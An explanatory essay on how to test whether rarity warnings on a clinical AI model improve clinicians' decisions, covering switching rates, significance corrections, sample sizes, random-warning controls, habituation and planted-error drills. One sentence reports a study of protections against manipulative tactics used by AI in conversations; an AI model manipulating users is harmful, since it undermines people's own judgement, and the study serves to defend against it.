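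In the clinic, where the model gets 78% of rare inputs right and clinicians get 60%, that ratio was about 2.4. If clinicians responded to a warning as these participants responded to highlighting, warning them in 1,000 cases would prevent about 24 bad switches and 44 good ones.

Even this calculation may overstate the benefit of highlighting. Bo, Wan and Anderson also count a switch from one wrong answer to another as harmful. Participants' first answers were right only 36% of the time, so both answers were probably wrong in about half of the "harmful" cases. Refusing to switch in those cases leaves the final answer wrong. If most of the 18-point fall came from those cases, highlighting saved very few right answers. If most of it came from cases where the participant had been right, highlighting saved more than the calculation suggests. A hospital should report the two kinds of case separately.

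The disclaimer looks much better because both rates improved. A warning that reliably improved both would pass the break-even test at any value of *h* / *o*. But the disclaimer had no significant effect on the ratio in the bean-counting task, and the law results come from only two questions.

The bean task also shows how much can depend on a definition. People can move only part of the way towards a suggested number, so the researchers measured how far each participant moved:

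weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 600, sees advice of 800 and settles on 700 has a weight of 0.5. When the researchers counted any weight above 0.01 as reliance, implicit answers cut correct reliance from 0.91 to 0.67 and raised correct self-reliance from 0.15 to 0.43. The ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.18. When they required a weight above 0.5, the ratio fell from 1.32 to 1.01 with implicit answers. Neither change in the ratio was significant, but a designer who picked the threshold after seeing the data could have reported either a rise or a fall.

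The ratio of good to bad switching rates is a poor main measure for a warning because it can rise while decisions get worse. Suppose a frightening warning cuts good switching from 70% to 10% and bad switching from 60% to 5%. The ratio rises from about 1.2 to 2, but in 1,000 cases with *h* = 0.50 and *o* = 0.30, the warning prevents 165 bad switches and 300 good ones. Designers should report both rates and apply the break-even rule using those rates and their own system's values of *h* and *o*.

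### How a harmful warning can pass a test

Researchers often make the advice wrong half the time, as Bo, Wan and Anderson did, to get enough of both kinds of case. This is sensible for measuring the two rates but misleading about overall accuracy. If clinicians are right 60% of the time and a warning has the same effects as highlighting, the warning adds about 2.6 correct decisions per 100 cases when the model is right 50% of the time, but removes about 2.0 when the model is right 78% of the time. These figures assume two possible diagnoses and that clinicians and the model make mistakes independently. In a long experiment, participants may also notice how bad the advice is and become warier than they would be in the clinic.

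*AI Knows Best?* (2025) comes closer to real use. Its participants judged whether tutors' responses were correct, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time, as in the original data. But the researchers made the AI's first five suggestions correct to keep participants from losing confidence, whereas a real clinician might see a model's worst mistake on the first day of using it.

A harmful warning will also pass if the test includes no rare inputs on which the model is right. People can then only gain by rejecting the prediction, so a warning that makes them reject everything gets a perfect score. Liu and colleagues criticise typical experiments for leaving out unfamiliar cases. The test needs four combinations: right and wrong predictions, each with and without a warning. Radensky and colleagues had all four for their rarity alert, but they had so few wrong predictions on unusual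 images that they presented a correctly classified image as a mistake.

A warning can change many diagnoses without changing overall accuracy. Suppose that in 1,000 cases, it stops doctors from switching from a right diagnosis to the model's wrong one 60 times, and from a wrong diagnosis to the model's right one 60 times. Accuracy stays the same, although 120 patients get a different diagnosis. Accuracy was the most common measure in Raees and Papangelis's review, used in 16 of the 22 studies.

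An improvement in accuracy can be just as misleading. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations raised the share of all cases where people followed a right prediction or overrode a wrong one (appropriate reliance) by 2.1 to 3.8 points. But participants became no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They followed the model somewhat more in general, which helped because it was right 75% of the time but could do harm with a worse model.

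Testing many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three altered versions on three measures, once for the law task and once for each of three definitions of reliance in the bean task, which made 36 comparisons. If none of the versions had any effect, a 5% significance threshold would still produce about two "significant" results on average. They followed their preregistered plan, which did not include a correction for this, and they acknowledge that a correction could change which results count as significant.

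One common correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with its rank. For the nine comparisons on the law questions, the threshold is 0.05 / 9 for the smallest p-value, twice that for the second smallest, and so on. The improvements in self-reliance from implicit answers (p = .002) and, narrowly, from highlighting (p = .01) remain significant, but the disclaimer's better ratio (p = .04) does not. The simplest protection is to name one main comparison in advance. For a rarity warning, it should be the net change in correct decisions, with the change in good switching reported beside it.

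*AI Watchdog* (2026) did apply the correction. It tested four ways of protecting people from manipulative tactics in AI conversations, comparing each with no protection. Only one, a dismissible prompt shown during the conversation, significantly reduced how often people went along with the AI.

### Giving some people warnings at random

If the group with the warning does better, the warning may have given people useful information about particular cases, or it may only have reminded them to be careful. A study can separate these explanations by adding a third group that sees the same warning equally often, but on cases that the software picks at random.

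The difference between the random group and the group without warnings is the effect of general caution. Comparing the rarity group with the random group then shows whether it helps to put the warnings on rare cases. If the rarity group does no better, the hospital has no reason to maintain a rarity detector. This comparison needs ordinary cases as well as rare ones, in realistic proportions, because otherwise the random warnings would fall on rare cases too.

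The flag's advantage over random warnings may be small. In the clinic with 10,000 patients, 74 of the 650 rarity warnings are attached to wrong predictions, compared with about 54 if the same number of warnings were assigned at random.

*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) used a random control to study the related question of when a system should give advice at all. The 1,096 participants each estimated how likely 50 criminal defendants were to break their release terms. For one group, a trained policy decided when to show an algorithm's estimate. Another group saw the estimate on random cases, as often as the policy had shown it on its training data. The score is 1 minus the average distance between the participant's final estimate and what happened, so higher is better.

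| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 |
| On random cases | 0.578 |
| Always, after a first answer | 0.578 |
| When the policy expected it to help | 0.622 |
| Exactly when it was more accurate than the participant's first answer | 0.653 |

Showing advice on random cases did as well as always showing it on this measure, and the trained policy did better than both. The policy's advantage therefore came from choosing the right cases rather than from showing less advice. On a second score that penalises large errors more heavily, showing advice on random cases did slightly worse than always showing it.

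The last row suggests another group to include when testing warnings. To find out how much a perfect policy would achieve, the researchers used the true outcomes to choose the cases, which no real system could do. A hospital could similarly warn one group on every wrong prediction and no others. If even this group gained little, a better error detector would be a waste of money, and the hospital should work on the wording instead.

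In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), the two tasks on which the AI withheld advice were also chosen at random, so they were no harder on average than the others.

Rarity warnings shown at random are false in most of the cases where they appear, so researchers should use them only in experiments on past cases, not in a working clinic. Afterwards, they should tell participants that some of the warnings were random.

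### How many cases the test needs

To compare good switching in two groups, a designer can estimate the number of cases needed in each with the formula

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 66% to 56%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.2244 + 0.2464) / 0.01, or about 370 cases per group.

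Those must all be cases where the model is right and the person's first answer is wrong. If one warned case in five is of this kind, each group needs about 1,850 warned cases. The clinic produces only 650 warnings for every 10,000 patients, so a trial on live patients would need about 28,500 patients per group. The hospital can instead run an experiment in which participants all judge the same past cases, chosen to include more of the kind needed.

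Ten points may also be too large a difference to look for. If a warning reduces bad switching by 18 points and *h* / *o* is 2.4, the warning does net harm if it also reduces good switching by more than about 7.6 points. Detecting a reduction of that size takes about 630 cases per group.

Bad switching is even harder to measure when the model is good. In the earlier example with shared mistakes, the clinician was right and the model was wrong in 5% of cases. Detecting a fall in bad switching from 56% to 46% takes about 390 such cases per group, and getting that many in the warned group takes nearly 7,800 warned cases.

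A study that is too small can make a harmful warning look safe. Bo, Wan and Anderson planned for about 200 law answers per group, enough to detect a change of 0.4 in the ratio. In perhaps 60 of those answers, the model was right and the person was wrong. With so few cases, the 14-point fall in good switching under highlighting is compatible with anything from a fall of about 30 points to a small rise, so the p-value of .1 is not evidence that highlighting left good switching unchanged.

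All these figures assume independent cases, but answers from one person tend to resemble each other. A stubborn clinician may reject nine predictions out of ten, with or without a warning, so the tenth answer adds little to the first nine. If each participant contributes *m* relevant cases, the designer should multiply the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With ten relevant cases each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The 370 cases become about 700, from roughly 70 people in each group. If the correlation were 1, ten answers from one person would be worth no more than one.

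Reusing the same few photographs causes a similar problem. If a thousand clinicians all judge the same two rashes, their answers provide good evidence about those two rashes but very little about any others.

### The first answer changes behaviour too

The two-stage design asks people for an answer before they see the model's prediction, which is itself a way to make them think. *To Trust or to Think* tested this step as one of three measures against over-reliance. A warning might therefore have a larger or smaller effect in a clinic where doctors see the prediction straight away than it had in the experiment.

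Bo, Wan and Anderson argue that online participants have no stake in the task and may immediately accept any advice they see, so they asked for a first answer before showing the advice. This was meant to imitate a student who tries a problem before asking ChatGPT. They also paid a bonus for each right answer, before and after the advice, and note that this may have encouraged hedging. A participant torn between two options could choose one first and the other second, which would look like a response to the advice. Paying for only one of the two answers, picked at random afterwards, would remove that incentive.

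A designer can check how much asking for a first answer matters by adding two groups that see the prediction immediately, one with the warning and one without. The designer can't count switches in these groups, but can still compare how often people's final answers are right when the prediction is right and when it is wrong. If the warning's effect differs between the two designs, the hospital should give more weight to the design that matches how its clinicians work.

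### Comparing people with an ideal user

The measures so far show how a warning changes decisions, but not how much better those decisions could have been. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with an ideal user who knows how often the person and the model are right in each kind of case and always follows whichever is more likely to be right.

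Suppose a person's first answer and the model's prediction differ in 100 cases, and in each case one of the two is right. The model is right in 80% of the 60 cases with sharp photographs and 30% of the 40 cases with blurred ones.

- Always following the model gives 60 right answers and never following it gives 40. The better of these, 60, is the baseline.
- The ideal user follows the model on the sharp photographs and the first answer on the blurred ones, for 48 + 28 = 76 right answers. This is the benchmark.
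- Suppose real clinicians switch in 70 cases and get 62 right. An ideal user who also had to switch 70 times would choose all 60 sharp photographs and 10 blurred ones, and get 72 right.

The clinicians fall 14 short of the benchmark. They lose four by switching too often (76 − 72), which Guo et al. call reliance loss, and ten by switching in the wrong cases (72 − 62), which they call discrimination loss. Guo et al. divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here 16, which gives 25% and 62.5%. A warning that only made these clinicians switch less often could recover at most the reliance loss.

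Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an earlier study that used law school admission questions. Participants followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Misjudging which questions to follow it on hurt their performance much more. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by also considering the participants' answers, so no warning could have helped much.

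The benchmark is hard to calculate when every case is different. Treating each case as its own kind sets the benchmark too high, because the ideal user then knows every answer. Guo et al. therefore also calculate a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases.

Considering an ideal user can also show, before the experiment begins, whether a warning could improve decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the value of a piece of information as how much it can improve an ideal user's expected result. By this definition, a flag marking an input as rare can have no value even when it is accurate. If the model is right on 92% of common inputs and 78% of rare ones, and clinicians are right on 60% of both, an ideal user with no other information would follow the model every time. The flag would lower their confidence but wouldn't change any decision. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision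 Value* (2026) traces this idea to older work in economics on when information has no value.

The flag can gain value when users combine it with other information, such as how certain they feel. Suppose clinicians who feel certain are right 90% of the time on both rare and common cases, while the model is right 92% of the time on common cases and less than 90% on rare ones. An ideal user who felt certain would follow the model on common cases and keep their own answer on rare ones. A designer can run this calculation on past data in an afternoon. If the flag has no value even to an ideal user, there is little point in testing it on real ones.

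### Warning fatigue and learning

People who see many unnecessary warnings learn to ignore them. This is likely in the clinic, where nearly eight warnings appear with correct predictions for every one that appears with a wrong prediction. Bo, Wan and Anderson suspect that a fixed disclaimer works best on new users or in short interactions. Half of their participants finished within ten minutes, so the experiment can't show how well the disclaimer would work after a month. But if a warning prevents more good switches than bad ones, patients are better off when clinicians stop reading it.

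In the study by von Felten and colleagues, 46 participants diagnosed fictitious patients with the help of two models. Over time, they relied more appropriately on the model trained on balanced data, but the model trained on too many dengue cases disrupted this learning. The researchers also noticed that experience with a model could influence participants' answers before they saw its advice. Late in a long experiment, a participant's first answer may therefore already reflect the model's influence.

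Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects, and the same four can be used to test a warning. The table gives invented figures for the share of correct decisions on rare inputs in the sixth month.

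| Clinicians | Correct decisions in month six |
|---|---|
| Never had warnings | 60% |
| First had warnings in month six | 66% |
| Had warnings from the start | 61% |
| Had warnings for five months, then lost them | 58% |

The immediate effect is the gain from seeing warnings for the first time, 66 − 60 = 6 points. The habituation effect is the change after long exposure to them, 61 − 66 = −5 points. Their sum, the global effect, is only 1 point. The skilling effect is the change in how well people work without the warning, 58 − 60 = −2 points.

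In a trial that measured only the global effect, the warning would seem to barely work. The breakdown shows that it works well on newcomers and then wears off, so the hospital might keep the wording and show it less often. The breakdown doesn't show why the warning wears off, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out.

In a stepped double wedge design, some clinicians have the assistance throughout, some never have it, some start at different times, and some stop at different times. With five periods, this makes ten schedules, so the design needs more clinicians than a simple comparison of two groups.

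A common alternative is to randomize whether the warning appears on each case. This is misleading if earlier cases affect later ones. A clinician who saw three warnings this morning may be more suspicious of a fourth prediction that has no warning, and the comparison will then understate the warning's effect. For the same reason, each participant in the random-warning control should stay in that group for every case.

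### Monitoring after launch

The hospital can first run the flag silently. The software records which patients would have triggered a warning but doesn't show the warning, while clinicians work as usual and enter a first answer before seeing the prediction. This gives the hospital its own values for *h*, *o* and the two rates of switching without a warning. After launch, the hospital can withhold warnings from a few randomly chosen clinicians for some months, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the patients or the season for an effect of the warning.

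Confirmed diagnoses will be hard to get because patients who recover rarely come back. The hospital should follow up a random sample of all warned patients.

Hunter and colleagues propose a more active check, the reliance drill, in which an organisation secretly puts mistakes into a system's output to see whether users notice. They suggest it could work like the fake scam emails companies send their own staff. In their medical example, a language model drafts replies to patients, and the drill puts a small but important error into about one draft in a thousand. If the doctor tries to send a draft with a planted error, the system blocks it. Doctors can suspend the drills when a message is urgent. Hunter and colleagues recommend telling users the result afterwards, and not running drills in live use where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons.

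These drills have a serious weakness as a test of a rarity warning, because every planted prediction is wrong and a clinician who rejects everything passes every time. Hunter et al. recognise that drills could push people into under-reliance. To check for this, they suggest a trial with at least 150 medical students that would compare overall performance with and without drills.

A hospital can reduce the problem by mixing in drills where the prediction is right. It could show clinicians a past case in which the model was right and most clinicians were wrong, with the rarity warning displayed, so it wouldn't have to falsify anything. Clinicians would fail if they rejected the prediction without re-examining the photograph. At one drill per thousand patients, the clinic would run only ten for every 10,000 patients, far too few to estimate how often clinicians switch. The drills would be mainly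 useful for training, and the photograph of the Lyme patient's rash would make a good first case.
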